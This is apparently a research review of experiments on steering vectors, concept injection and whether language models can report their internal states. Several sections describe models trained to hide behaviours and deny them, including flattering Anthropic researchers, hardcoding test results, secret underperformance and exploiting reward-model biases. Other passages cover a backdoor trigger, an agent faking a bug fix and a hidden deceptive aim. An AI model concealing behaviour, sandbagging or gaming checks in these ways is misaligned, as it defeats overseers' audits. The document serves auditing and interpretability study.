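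They then removed the J-lens vector for the implied concept ("France" in this example) in one of two bands of layers. Removing it late, between 75% and 92% of the way through the network, made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks, as one would expect if those layers prepare the output. Removing it earlier, between 38% and 54%, had essentially no effect when the task was to name the concept, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when the task was to avoid it.

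The researchers had selected items with low failure rates, so almost any disturbance would tend to raise those rates. As a control, they suppressed another concept from the same category with a change of equal size. This had a significantly smaller effect, so the model seems to use the early representation of "France" to avoid saying the word.

The naming result complicates the connection between the J-space and verbal report, because naming the country is a report, and the model could still do it after the ablation removed the country's J-lens vector from a large part of the middle layers. The information must have reached the later layers by another route, possibly through the rest of the activation or through related words such as "Paris", which the ablation didn't remove. Like the other ablations, this one removes reportable content without steering whatever takes its place.

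### Two formats for the same fact

In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) directly steer a less reportable representation. They study how the open model Qwen3-32B tracks the people in a list such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." While the model processes the sentence about Bob, its activations contain information about Bob in one format, which they call the current-entity slot, and about Alice in another, the prior-entity slot.

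To find the slots, they made 10,000 prompts that each describe eight characters, and each description implies one of 15 traits. They recorded the activation at the end of every sentence and trained a probe to predict the traits of all the characters described so far. The probe contains several linear classifiers, one for each slot. Its scores for the possible traits of character *e*, given the activation *h* at position *t*, are

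Σₖ α_{*e*,*t*,*k*} *W*ₖᵀ*h*,

where *W*ₖ holds the weights of classifier *k*. The α values are also computed from the activation, and determine how much each classifier contributes.

With one classifier, the probe was right 29.7% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. Using two classifiers raised this to 47.0%, and using four raised it to 56.3%. Llama 3.3 70B and a much smaller Qwen model showed a similar improvement from one classifier to two. In Qwen3-32B, the weights for the two main slots had a correlation of 0.11, so the direction for "the current character is tall" was almost unrelated to the one for "the previous character is tall".

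For the steering experiment, Bogdan and Lindsey asked the model whether any neighbours in a list have opposite traits. They used lists without such a conflict, and edited the activation at Bob's trait word, "cool", so that it would represent the previous character as uncool instead of tall. They added the vector

λ(*v*_prior(uncool) − *v*_prior(tall)),

where *v*_prior(*x*) is the average activation at a trait word when the previous character has trait *x*, and λ is 0.1. Applying it at the input to the MLP layers made the model more likely to report a conflict. Reversing its sign made the model less likely to do so.

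This is evidence that the prior-entity slot influences the model's judgement. Bogdan and Lindsey compared steering with opposite signs instead of using random directions, which helps rule out general damage. When they steered the current-entity slot in the same experiment, both signs made "yes" more likely, which suggests that this steering mainly disrupted the model.

They used patching instead of steering to test whether the model can use the prior-entity slot to answer direct questions. They copied the activations at Bob's tokens from a run in which Alice had a different trait, then asked the model whether anyone in the list is tall, or which character is tall. The patch had almost no effect on either answer, although a probe can read Alice's trait from Bob's tokens. Patching Alice's own tokens changed both answers.

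The two halves of this evidence aren't quite comparable, because the researchers steered the model in one and patched it in the other. In a footnote, Bogdan and Lindsey mention that steering with prior-entity directions also had no effect when the model recited the whole list. This nearly passes the two-part test, since steering along the same kind of direction changes the judgement about conflicts but not the recited traits. However, they give no figures for this result and don't say whether the steering strength and positions were the same.

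Two of the patching experiments are more closely matched. When the model was asked who came after Alice, patching the tokens of the characters that follow in the list changed the name it gave. The same kind of edit at the same kind of position therefore affects an answer about the order of the characters but not an answer about their traits.

Bogdan and Lindsey compare the effect of steering to blindsight, but warn against treating the model too much like a person. The comparison is imperfect because the behaviour they steered is itself a verbal answer. The prior-entity slot affects what the model says about the relation between Alice and Bob, but not how it answers direct questions about Alice.

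The model may also fail to report from the prior-entity slot because Alice's own tokens still carry her real trait, and it can use those instead. To show that the model can't report from the slot, researchers would have to remove the trait information from Alice's tokens and check whether the model still fails to report the copy at Bob's tokens.

Bogdan and Lindsey also tested models on sentences that attach two facts to one word, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", followed by a sentence that reverses the roles for drinks. Qwen3-32B barely beat chance at completing statements about what one of them prepares or consumes. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence, so the difficulty seems to come from storing both facts in the same place.

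Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently, which suggests that the limitation doesn't apply to every model. They may be able to answer questions from both facts on a single token, or they may spread the facts over neighbouring tokens. Their answers alone don't show which.

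## Asking steered models about their own state

Researchers can look for silent steering with concept injection, which means adding a vector for a known concept to a model's activations and asking the model whether it notices anything. The steering is silent if the vector changes the model's behaviour but the model answers no. However, the model may also answer no when the vector had no effect, and it may answer yes without having detected anything.

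### The concept-injection protocol

Lindsey introduced the method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) and tested it on Claude models up to Opus 4.1. He made vectors for 50 words from "Tell me about" prompts, using the procedure that Gurnee and colleagues later used for their concept vectors.

He told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on half the trials. Then he asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. On injection trials, he started adding the vector just before the question and continued until the end of the answer.

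Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers. A trial succeeded only if the answer was coherent, claimed to detect an injected thought, and named the right concept or a closely related one. The claim also had to come before the concept's name or together with it, so that the steered model could not have inferred the thought from a word it had already written.

Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected at the best strength and layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. No production model claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. With 50 trials per setting, 20% is ten successes, so the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 33%. Picking the best layer after seeing the results also slightly inflates the figure.

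The direction of the vector mattered as well as its size. Vectors for abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" worked best. Random vectors had no effect until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength that worked well for concepts. Even at that length, the model noticed only 9 out of 100 random vectors.

### What a denial leaves open

Even the best models failed on about four trials in five. In some of these trials, the vector may have steered the model without the model being able to report it. But a vector can also be too weak to affect anything, or so strong that the answer is incoherent. The model might detect the injection but name the wrong concept, or it might deny having thoughts because it was trained to.

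Lindsey saw something like silent steering when he injected vectors at later layers. The model sometimes mentioned the concept without recognising an injected thought, or recognised it only after writing the word. To measure this properly, researchers have to compare the vector's effect on ordinary output with its effect on the model's report.

*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) makes this comparison in models that handle both images and text. The researchers asked about injected thoughts on some trials, and on others asked only for the main object and the first word that came to mind. The second kind of trial measures how much the vector steers the output when the model isn't asked about injected thoughts. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the injected concept in 8.7% of trials when asked for the first word, but in only 3.3% when asked about injected thoughts. The vector therefore influenced the model's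 choice of word more than its report of the content. Both rates are low, though, and the 3.3% counts only exact matches.

The same model claimed to detect an injection in 61% of trials. Gemma-3-27B showed the opposite pattern, naming the concept more often when asked about its thoughts than when only steered. In 34.7% of trials, it detected and named the concept without claiming to see it in the image.

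Ferrara's pain direction is still the clearer case of steering that the model cannot report, because it changed which button the model pressed and not just which word it wrote.

### Does steering just make "yes" likelier?

The model usually answers no to the injection question, so anything that pushes it towards yes will look like detection. The vectors might favour yes answers in general, or they might make the model less certain, bringing the probabilities of yes and no closer together. Lindsey tested both ideas by injecting the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The rate of yes answers did not rise.

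In Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, injection also pushed the model towards answering "YES" to factual questions. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, subtracted the model's score for "NO" from its score for "YES". Without an injection, the difference was −3.96. Their strongest injection at the first layer raised it by 3.19 when they asked about injected thoughts, and by 3.22 when they asked factual questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999.

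The model would still have denied that injection most of the time, because −3.96 plus 3.19 is −0.77, which gives "YES" only about a 32% chance against "NO". The apparent detection accuracy of 97.3% was calculated after correcting for the model's usual preference for "NO".

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same problem in the same model, at the same layers and strengths, so it adds little independent evidence. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites a similar result by Godet in Mistral-22B.

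Results for larger open models look more like Claude's. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the factual control on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 15,000 steered trials each. For each model, steering noticeably raised the "yes" rate on only one of the questions it normally answered with "no". For Llama, that question was whether snakes have eyelids (11.2%), and for Qwen, whether the model has a special interest in fruits (22.7%).

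Factual questions are a weak control, however, because a model may be far more certain that Australia is smaller than Asia than that nobody has injected a thought. A loss of confidence could therefore change only its answer about the injection. Lederman and Mahowald also asked absurd questions in the same format as the injection question. They told Qwen that on half the trials they would give it the feeling of having hands, or that Donald Trump would inject thoughts into a cow's mind. At one of the best layers, with strong steering, Qwen claimed to feel hands 29% of the time and agreed about the cow 16.3% of the time, while it detected real injections 30–60% of the time. A bias towards answering yes therefore explains part of the effect, but probably not all of it.

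There are also arguments against each version of the objection. One version is that a single direction *y* promotes "yes", so adding a vector *v* changes the "yes" score by *y*·*v*. Subtracting *v* would then change the score by −*y*·*v*, so adding and subtracting *v* can't both raise it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested this in Gemma 3 27B by adding and subtracting the difference between two concept vectors. For pairs of concepts that the model usually detects, both triggered detection 23.3% of the time.

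That rules out a single "yes" direction as the whole explanation, but not uncertainty, since steering in either direction might make the model less certain. But if uncertainty only made the choice between yes and no more random, the "yes" rate could approach 50% but not exceed it. Qwen3-VL-8B answered "yes" 61% of the time, which is above this limit, and random injections raised its rate to only 9%.

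In Gemma, the direction that separates detected from undetected concepts promotes words such as "facts" and "knowledge", and demotes "confused" and "ambiguous". If the model detected injections because they confused it, the direction should do the opposite. This evidence depends on interpreting a few words from a logit lens, so measuring the uncertainty of the model's answers would be more convincing.

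### Asking where the injection is

Hahami and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.1-8B could locate an injection, a task where a bias towards answering yes doesn't help. They showed the model ten sentences, injected a vector into one, and asked which one it was. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. When they injected vectors into two sentences at different strengths, it picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

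So the model that failed the yes-or-no test does have some access to the injection. But these results come from injections in the first few layers, and accuracy fell to chance after about layer 10. Rubin and colleagues found a similar decline with depth. An injection at layer 2 is similar to changing the input, so the model may just be picking out an odd-looking sentence.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used ten labelled words and let the model answer "none". It took the highest-scoring answer at the first output position, so the model had no text of its own to reason from. Averaged over six ways of labelling the words, Qwen3-4B located the injection in 54% of trials, Llama-3.1-8B in 44% and Gemma-3-12B in 66%. With random vectors of the same length in place of concepts, accuracy was below chance.

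These figures somewhat overstate the models' ability, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in a preliminary test. In trials without an injection, Llama still named a position 37% of the time, and 87% of the time when the labels were digits in shuffled order.

The study explains more fully than most why a model fails to report something. It identifies about 32 attention heads in each model, 3–4% of the total, that influence whether the model reports any position. One or two heads in a later layer help select which position it names. When the researchers reset the first group to its values from a run without an injection, the model tended to answer "none", even if the later heads still carried information about the position.

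They also compared concepts that the models located well with those they located badly. An attention head compares a query with a key at each position to decide where to attend. For the well-located concepts, the main change in the keys was 1.08 to 1.22 times as large as for the others, but the heads' queries responded to it 1.2 to 1.8 times as strongly. A vector can therefore go unreported mainly because the heads that trigger reports respond weakly to it, rather than because it changes the activations less.

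A silent direction could work in exactly this way. But Zou and colleagues didn't test whether the badly located concepts still steered anything else.

### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model both detected the injection and named the concept. Separating the two makes the models look better at the first and worse at the second:

| Model | Claims to detect an injection | Detects it and names the concept | False alarms |
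|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B, moderate strength | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |

The first two rows are from Lederman and Mahowald, and they use the best layer for each measure and exclude incoherent answers. The third row is from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*.

When Qwen named the wrong concept, it chose "apple" in 74.8% of 4,733 cases. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. If the model had partial access to the injected concept, its wrong guesses should be related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess.

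Three further experiments support this. The first replaced the model's earlier "Ok." with the concept word, such as "Bread." This raised Qwen's correct identifications by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detections by up to 11.4, and produced no false alarms in trials without steering.

In the second test, they stopped steering before Qwen began its answer. Detection hardly changed, but at later layers the model mentioned the concept much less often. In the third test, they measured how soon each guess appeared. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words, while correct ones took 15 to 43, depending on the layer. Many of the correct names therefore seem to come from the vector steering the text rather than from the model recognising the concept and reporting it.

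After the steering stopped, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues could still tell the injected concept apart from others on a list, using what a Qwen model had stored from the earlier tokens. Lederman and Mahowald note this result and argue that the information may persist without the model being able to use it when it reports.

The two-part test requires separating noticing the steering from naming its content. A model that answers "yes, something about an apple" when the vector represents algorithms has noticed the steering but has not reported its content. When Gurnee and colleagues injected J-space components and remainders, they tested only naming.

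### Wording, refusal and late layers

The same injection can produce a denial under one prompt and a correct report under another. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites an extreme example in which Pearson-Vogel and colleagues raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9% by giving it accurate information about how introspection might work.

More explanation in the prompt doesn't always help a model detect injections. In Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B, describing injections as "strong associations" led to more false alarms and fewer correct detections. Requiring a rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma but not in Qwen. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the injected concept.

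Training also affects what a model will report. Chat models learn to refuse some requests and often to deny having thoughts, so *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* ablated Gemma's refusal direction. The detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, the rate of both detecting and naming the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%, and the false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. At this steering strength, more than half of the ordinary model's denials evidently didn't come from a lack of information.

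The base version of Gemma claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection and in about the same share of trials with one, so it showed no ability to tell the two apart that chat training could later hide. In OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published a copy after each training stage, that ability appeared only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

The paper traces Gemma's denials to "gate" features in the later layers, which promote the answer "no". These features are most active when there is no injection, and a strong injection in either direction makes them less active. When the researchers reset the top-ranked gates to their values from a run without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also tested naming by starting the model's reply with a claim of detection. The same reset lowered correct answers only from 57.7% to 46.2%, so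 the model could still often name the concept even though it usually denied the injection when asked without that opening.

Lederman and Mahowald found a related pattern with the logit lens. On trials where the models denied an injection, "yes" was much more likely relative to "no" in the middle layers than in runs without an injection, but the last layers then suppressed it. On the factual questions, injection mostly made "yes" less likely in the lens, so a general bias toward "yes" doesn't explain the result. The size of the effect is unclear because the reported increase is 10- to 1,000-fold in the main text but at least a million-fold in an appendix.

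These models still failed to report the injection, because a report here means the model's answer in words. But a different prompt, or a small change to the later layers, might have produced a report. A single denial is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot report a vector. A convincing study would try several wordings, including one that starts the model's reply with a claim that it detected an injection.

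### Reading a state or inferring it from text

A correct answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have used its activations directly or inferred the answer from text it had already written. Lindsey requires that the internal state influence the answer without passing through that text. He enforces this roughly by rejecting answers that name the concept before claiming to detect it. Hahami and Zou and their colleagues used a stricter test, taking the answer from the first token, when the model has no earlier output to read.

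A model can also make inferences from the prompt. Steering changes which words the model predicts, so it may assign ordinary text a low probability and could infer from this that someone has tampered with it. Lederman and Mahowald tried to test for this by showing a steered Qwen a transcript of another model and asking whether that model had received an injection. Qwen had no evidence about the other model, yet for many injection layers it answered yes about as often as when asked about itself.

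At some early layers, however, Qwen said yes much more often when asked about itself than about another model. Lederman and Mahowald took this as evidence of direct access in an earlier version of their paper, but lost confidence in that interpretation when they noticed that the question about the other model was also much longer. When they asked Qwen about itself in an equally long prompt, its detection rate at those layers was low too. Asking a short question about another model raised the "yes" rate, though often not to the level of the short question about Qwen itself.

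Another weakness of the comparison is that a steered model might detect a disturbance in its own activations and wrongly attribute it to the model in the transcript. A "yes" about the other model could then come from real detection but would look like bias or inference.

Lindsey's strongest evidence that models consult earlier activations comes from a different task. He asked Claude which word came to mind when it read a sentence, but filled in its answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If he had injected the "bread" vector while the model read the sentence, it more often said the answer was intentional. Injecting the vector later, during the follow-up question, had no similar effect.

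The visible text was the same in every case, so it alone can't explain the change. Some of the models apparently compared the word with what they had been representing just before it. But they also made up reasons why "bread" had come to mind that left out the actual cause. The injection influenced what the models said about their intentions, and they didn't report it, although Lindsey didn't ask about an injection here.

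In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that models detect injections accurately but question what this detection involves. A model might represent a fact about its own state, or it might just detect and report irregularities, much as it would a strange word in a text. Zou and colleagues consider these explanations compatible. They count detecting an internally caused anomaly as introspection if the report depends on the anomaly, doesn't pass through the model's output, and isn't a direct translation of the injected concept into words.

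The disagreement matters more for claims about self-awareness than for the two-part test. Sensitivity to irregularities would be enough for a model to report that something is wrong, but not to identify what the vector represents.

### Self-correction under steering

Models sometimes comment on the effects of steering without being asked. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five open models to explain everyday subjects while using a sparse-autoencoder feature to steer them towards an unrelated topic. They set the steering strength so that a model's first attempt would score about 30 out of 100 for relevance.

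In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while a feature for body positions was active. It began with standing, sitting and lying positions, then said it had made a mistake and started again. The second attempt scored 75, although it contained a stray reference to a law of optics.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of steered responses and improved it in about half of those cases, or 3.8% of all responses. The four smaller models did so less than 1% of the time. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials. In more than nine out of ten responses, the steering damaged the answer and the model didn't mention it. But McKenzie and colleagues didn't ask the model whether it noticed anything, so these responses can't be counted as denials.

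The model's own text is enough to cause the restarts, so they need not show awareness of the steering. McKenzie and colleagues took the openings of responses in which Llama had corrected itself and gave them to the same model with the steering switched off. The unsteered model corrected itself in 7–13.5% of trials, compared with 2–3% for the steered model in a matched comparison. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering. Steering therefore produced the irrelevant text and also made the model less likely to correct it.

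Telling the model to stop if it noticed itself going off topic raised the restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%. The instruction may have made the model check its text more carefully, or just made it more likely to write phrases such as "wait, that's not right".

It is harder to explain how the model stays on topic after a restart, because the steering continues. McKenzie and colleagues scored continuations written under steering. The average score was 8.7 with no opening text, 54.5 after the model's own correction, and 30.4 after a relevant passage of matching length. Recent relevant text thus accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from some internal resistance to the vector, or the correction might simply be more effective text than the passage.

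## Training models to report, and what it changes

Most of the denials in these experiments came from models that had not been trained to report on their activations, so lack of training might fully explain them. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, tested this by fine-tuning seven open chat models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to report whether someone had injected a concept and to name it.

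The training used a LoRA adapter, a small trainable addition that leaves the original weights frozen. For each weight matrix *W* it modifies, the adapter adds a product *BA*, where *B* has *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows, and *r* is the adapter's rank. This adapter had rank 32, while a rank-1 adapter can change each modified matrix's output along only one direction.

### Teaching models to detect steering

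The training vectors came from "Tell me about" prompts for 500 concepts. Fonseca Rivera and Africa injected each vector at the last token of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way through the network. Half of the detection examples contained an injected concept for the model to name. In a quarter, the prompt suggested a different concept from the injected one. An eighth contained a random vector of matching length, and an eighth had no injected vector. In both of these cases, the model had to answer that there was no injection.

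Of the trained models tested on 121 new concepts, Qwen2.5-32B did best, detecting 95.5% of injections and naming 71.2% of the concepts. Before training, it detected 7.9% of injections. Llama 3 8B did worst, detecting 43.3% and naming 29.1%. No model raised a false alarm in the main test, but that test had only 125 clean trials, so the true rate could be as high as about 3%. In a separate test of where to inject the vector, Gemma 2 9B raised false alarms on 4–6% of clean trials.

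Detection also depended on how the researchers had computed the vector. They tried other methods, rescaled all the vectors to the same length, and measured their cosine similarity to the kind used in training:

| Method | Similarity to training vectors | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means (used in training) | 1.00 | 89% |
| Difference between cluster centres | 0.91 | 96% |
| Logistic regression probe | 0.86 | 91% |
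| Ridge regression probe | 0.70 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Linear discriminant | 0.24 | 9% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

None of the methods gave a similarity between 0.29 and 0.70, so it's unclear where detection starts to fail. The principal-component vectors, which follow the direction in which a concept's activations vary most, could be candidates for silent steering, but the experiment measured only whether the model detected them, not whether they changed its behaviour.

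### A new route or a new detector

Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that the models learned to detect a family of directions rather than unusual activations in general. The training data partly guaranteed this result, because it taught the models to answer "no" to random vectors.

Their theory suggests that random vectors would otherwise be easy to notice. It treats ordinary activations as normally distributed with covariance Σ, so the success of the best possible detector depends on α√(*v*ᵀΣ⁻¹*v*), where *v* is the injected vector and α its strength. Suppose *v* has length one and activations vary along it independently of other directions. A push of 2 units is four standard deviations if the standard deviation along *v* is 0.5, but only half of one if it is 4. Activations vary little along most directions, so a random vector should usually stand out.

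To see how detection works, the researchers subtracted Gemma's unsteered activation from its steered one at each layer. The differences for new concepts had a cosine similarity to a shared "detection direction" of about 0.2 at the injection layer and about 0.75 by the last layer.

They also fitted a linear formula that predicts the last-layer difference from the injected vector. Its predictions had a similarity of 0.85 to the real differences, although always predicting the shared direction should score about 0.75. Adding the predicted difference at the last layer made a detection report as likely as ordinary steering did (a probability of about 0.50), while adding the original concept vector there gave a probability of 0.33.

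Gemma transforms injected vectors in a similarly predictable way before training, but the result points in a direction that doesn't trigger a report in the trained model. Fonseca Rivera and Africa therefore think training redirected an existing computation instead of building a new one. This would fit Lederman and Mahowald's finding that models not trained to report carry a "yes" signal that their last layers suppress.

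A shared direction can explain why the model says yes, but not how it tells anger from fear. To name concepts it had never seen in training, the model must have used what their vectors already represented. It might do this without recognising anything, if it has learned to begin "I detect an injected thought about" and the vector then makes the concept's name the most likely next word. Even so, the vector's content now shows up in the answer, which rarely happened before. I think the training both taught the model to detect one family of vectors and enabled their content to influence what it says.

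On the same Gemma model, detection rose with the adapter's strength, from 0% with the adapter off to 43% at half strength, 77% at 0.7 and 100% at 0.9. The adapter changed how the model processed the vectors, much as the copying layer did in the three-dimensional example. A model that cannot report a subspace at one stage of training may therefore be able to report it after further training.

Fine-tuning can probably teach a model to report much of what a probe can decode from its activations, so a report from the trained model doesn't show that the original model could have given it. Fine-tuning may also change much else about the model. Gemma's score on school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0% with the adapter at full strength, but only to 78.1% at half strength.

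### Describing a trained disposition

Some models can describe what they have learned without being trained to describe it. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to choose risky options, which were not labelled as risky, described themselves as risk-seeking. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives the example of a model fine-tuned on insecure code that could state, "The code I write is insecure".

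Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found a simple mechanism for the risk result in Gemma 3 12B. They trained an adapter on one layer and recorded what it added to the activations on a training example and on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The additions nearly all lay along the same line, so the adapter was in effect a steering vector. They also trained a vector directly, without an adapter, and it produced the self-descriptions about as well.

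Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, extended this to insecure code and to a game in which the model tries to make someone say a secret word. They scored the share of answers that counted as self-aware:

| What they added to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | Word game, two secret words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapter on all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72, 0.68 |
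| Rank-1 adapter on one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66, 0.56 |
| One vector, trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66, 0.61 |

A single vector can capture most of the effect. The vectors for risk and insecure code were nearly perpendicular, and steering with one produced the other's self-description in at most 22% of answers. Bozoukov and colleagues take this to mean that self-awareness has a separate representation in each domain. But the results may only show that one vector represents risk and the other represents insecure code.

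This reading also makes the self-descriptions less impressive. A vector that represents risk could make a model choose the gamble and also answer "risk" when asked which it prefers, without the model drawing on information about its own tendencies. When Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the vector from a model trained to play safe, the top words included "cautious" and "lowering", but also "clarinet", which has no obvious connection to caution. If the same vector also changes the model's choices, then it steers behaviour and can be reported, but the report is just another output that the vector pushes in the same direction.

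One failed experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closer to steering that the model cannot report. They trained Gemma to take risks when the prompt contained a trigger and to play safe otherwise. Adding a single vector at the last token, whether or not the trigger was present, was enough to make the model do this almost perfectly on new examples. The vector may work by making that token attend to the trigger. But the model did worse than the original Gemma when they tested whether it could report having a backdoor.

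The vector therefore changed the model's choices without leading the model to report correctly. However, Betley and colleagues had more success with the same task, so the failure may be specific to this model or training run. The vector might also represent something like "attend to the trigger", in which case a question about backdoors isn't quite about what the vector represents.

### Drawing out behaviour that a model denies

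Training can suppress a model's self-reports as well as teach them. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses AuditBench, a set of 56 models that each have a hidden behaviour and were further trained not to confess it. One flatters Anthropic researchers but treats other users normally, and another cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. Shenoy and colleagues examined a version of each, and neither admitted its behaviour under direct questioning or adversarial prompts.

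To get round these denials, they fine-tuned hundreds of variants of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks or bringing up tidal pools in any conversation. They then trained one adapter across the variants to make each describe its own behaviour. With an adapter of this kind, the two AuditBench models described their hidden behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers. Across the whole set, an automated investigator identified the behaviour in 59% of attempts with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool.

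The adapter probably draws on information the models already have. When Shenoy and colleagues replaced it in Qwen3-14B with one fixed vector added at one layer, the models described their learned behaviour correctly 2.38 times as often as with no intervention. The vector is the same for every variant, so it can't contain information about which behaviour a particular variant has learned. It can only make the model more likely or better able to express that information.

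The adapter's reports are often false, though. When a model has none of the behaviours in the adapter's training data, the adapter still tends to make it claim one. Two models that secretly underperformed on tests claimed some such behaviour in 33.0% of answers, but similar models that didn't underperform also claimed it in 15.8%. A correct report from a model with an adapter is therefore weak evidence unless the same adapter doesn't produce that report on models without the behaviour.

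The adapter also missed some important content. One model had learned to exploit 52 biases in the reward models that score answers during training. The adapter raised the number of these biases that the model reported from 2 to 16, but the model never reported that it aimed to score well with reward models. Gurnee and colleagues found "reward" and "bias" in J-lens readings of the original model that this one replicates, even on arithmetic questions. The lens can evidently detect a word in one model that is missing from the reports of a similar model trained to report.

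Most side effects of fine-tuning are unintended. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained adapters to report them. They collected 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, measured how their responses to harmful requests differed from those of the original models, and used the differences as the correct answers. The adapters' reports of whether a model had become safer or riskier generalised to new models and new categories of harm, which suggests that the method doesn't depend on researchers deliberately implanting the behaviour.

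### Detection without resistance

A model that can report a steering vector can still be steered by it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered models towards wrong answers to factual questions, before and after detection training. The training made the steering more successful in all five models they tested. In Gemma, the share of answers that matched the chosen wrong answer rose from 14.1% to 39.6%.

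Part of the reason is that strong steering made the untrained models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The training also weakened safety even without steering. Qwen2.5-32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after training, compared with 1% before. The researchers suggest that the detection signal reaches the report but doesn't feed back into the computation that produces other answers. The training didn't reward correct answers under steering, so there was no particular reason for the models to learn to give them.

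### Training what a model would say

Gurnee and colleagues tested the connection in the other direction. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say in some situation should change what it does there, even when nobody asks. They call their method counterfactual reflection training, and applied it to Claude Haiku 4.5:

1. Give the model 10,000 tasks and stop each attempt at a random point.
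2. Add a question that asks the model to reflect, for example on the most honest thing it could do now.
3. Have the model write a reflection with the help of 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out the values the company wants Claude to have.
4. Remove the principles, and train the model to produce only the reflection.

The training never rewards honest behaviour in the task itself, and the tests include no request for a reflection. In the first test, the model takes over from an agent that failed to find a software bug and faked one by editing the code. The model must then write a progress summary. In the second, its instructions give it a professional role with a hidden deceptive aim, such as exaggerating legal risks to increase fees, and a user asks an innocent question. A language model grades the answers from 0 for open disclosure to 1 for active deception.

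After the training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the J-lens readings, before the model had written anything. Gurnee and colleagues then ablated the J-lens vectors for these words, 176 of them in the first test and 63 in the second:

| Test and model | Normal score | Score after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Faked bug, original model | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Faked bug, reflection-trained model | 0.07 | 0.22 |
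| Hidden aim, original model | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Hidden aim, reflection-trained model | 0.05 | 0.23 |

On the faked-bug test, the ablation removed most of the improvement. General damage is an unlikely explanation, because the same ablation left the original model's score unchanged. So training a model to report can change its behaviour, here mainly through representations that it can report.

The hidden-aim test gave a less clear result. The trained model's score rose by 0.18, but the original model's also rose by 0.10, so some of the increase is probably unrelated to the training. The gap between the two models was 0.33 before the ablation and 0.25 after it, so about three-quarters of the benefit remained, compared with only about a sixth in the faked-bug test.

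The surviving benefit must come from something the ablation didn't reach. That something could be outside the J-space, which would make it a candidate for silent steering towards honesty. But the researchers ablated only words from a list about ethics and reflection, and the model might equally well be using words that weren't on it, such as "client" or "refuse". Researchers could test this by ablating every J-lens vector that the training made more active, whatever its topic, and then asking the model what it was considering.

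## Whether influence and reportability can be separated

A language model acts only by producing tokens, so any subspace that changes its behaviour must change its output somewhere. The model's reports about its own state are also output, so one could object that no such subspace can be completely unreportable.

Gurnee and colleagues use the same fact to explain why the J-space consists of words. If tokens are the model's "only mode of action", intermediate results are conveniently kept in a format that later layers can turn into tokens with little translation. They predict that models that also generate images could develop a visual part of the J-space.

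The objection is right that influence always reaches the output, but this doesn't mean the model can always report the content. A direction that makes a model press "delete" raises the score of one token after one prompt. To report the direction's content, the model would have to produce a different word after a different prompt. In the three-dimensional example, behaviour and report depended on the same activation in different ways, so a direction could change the behaviour without changing the report.

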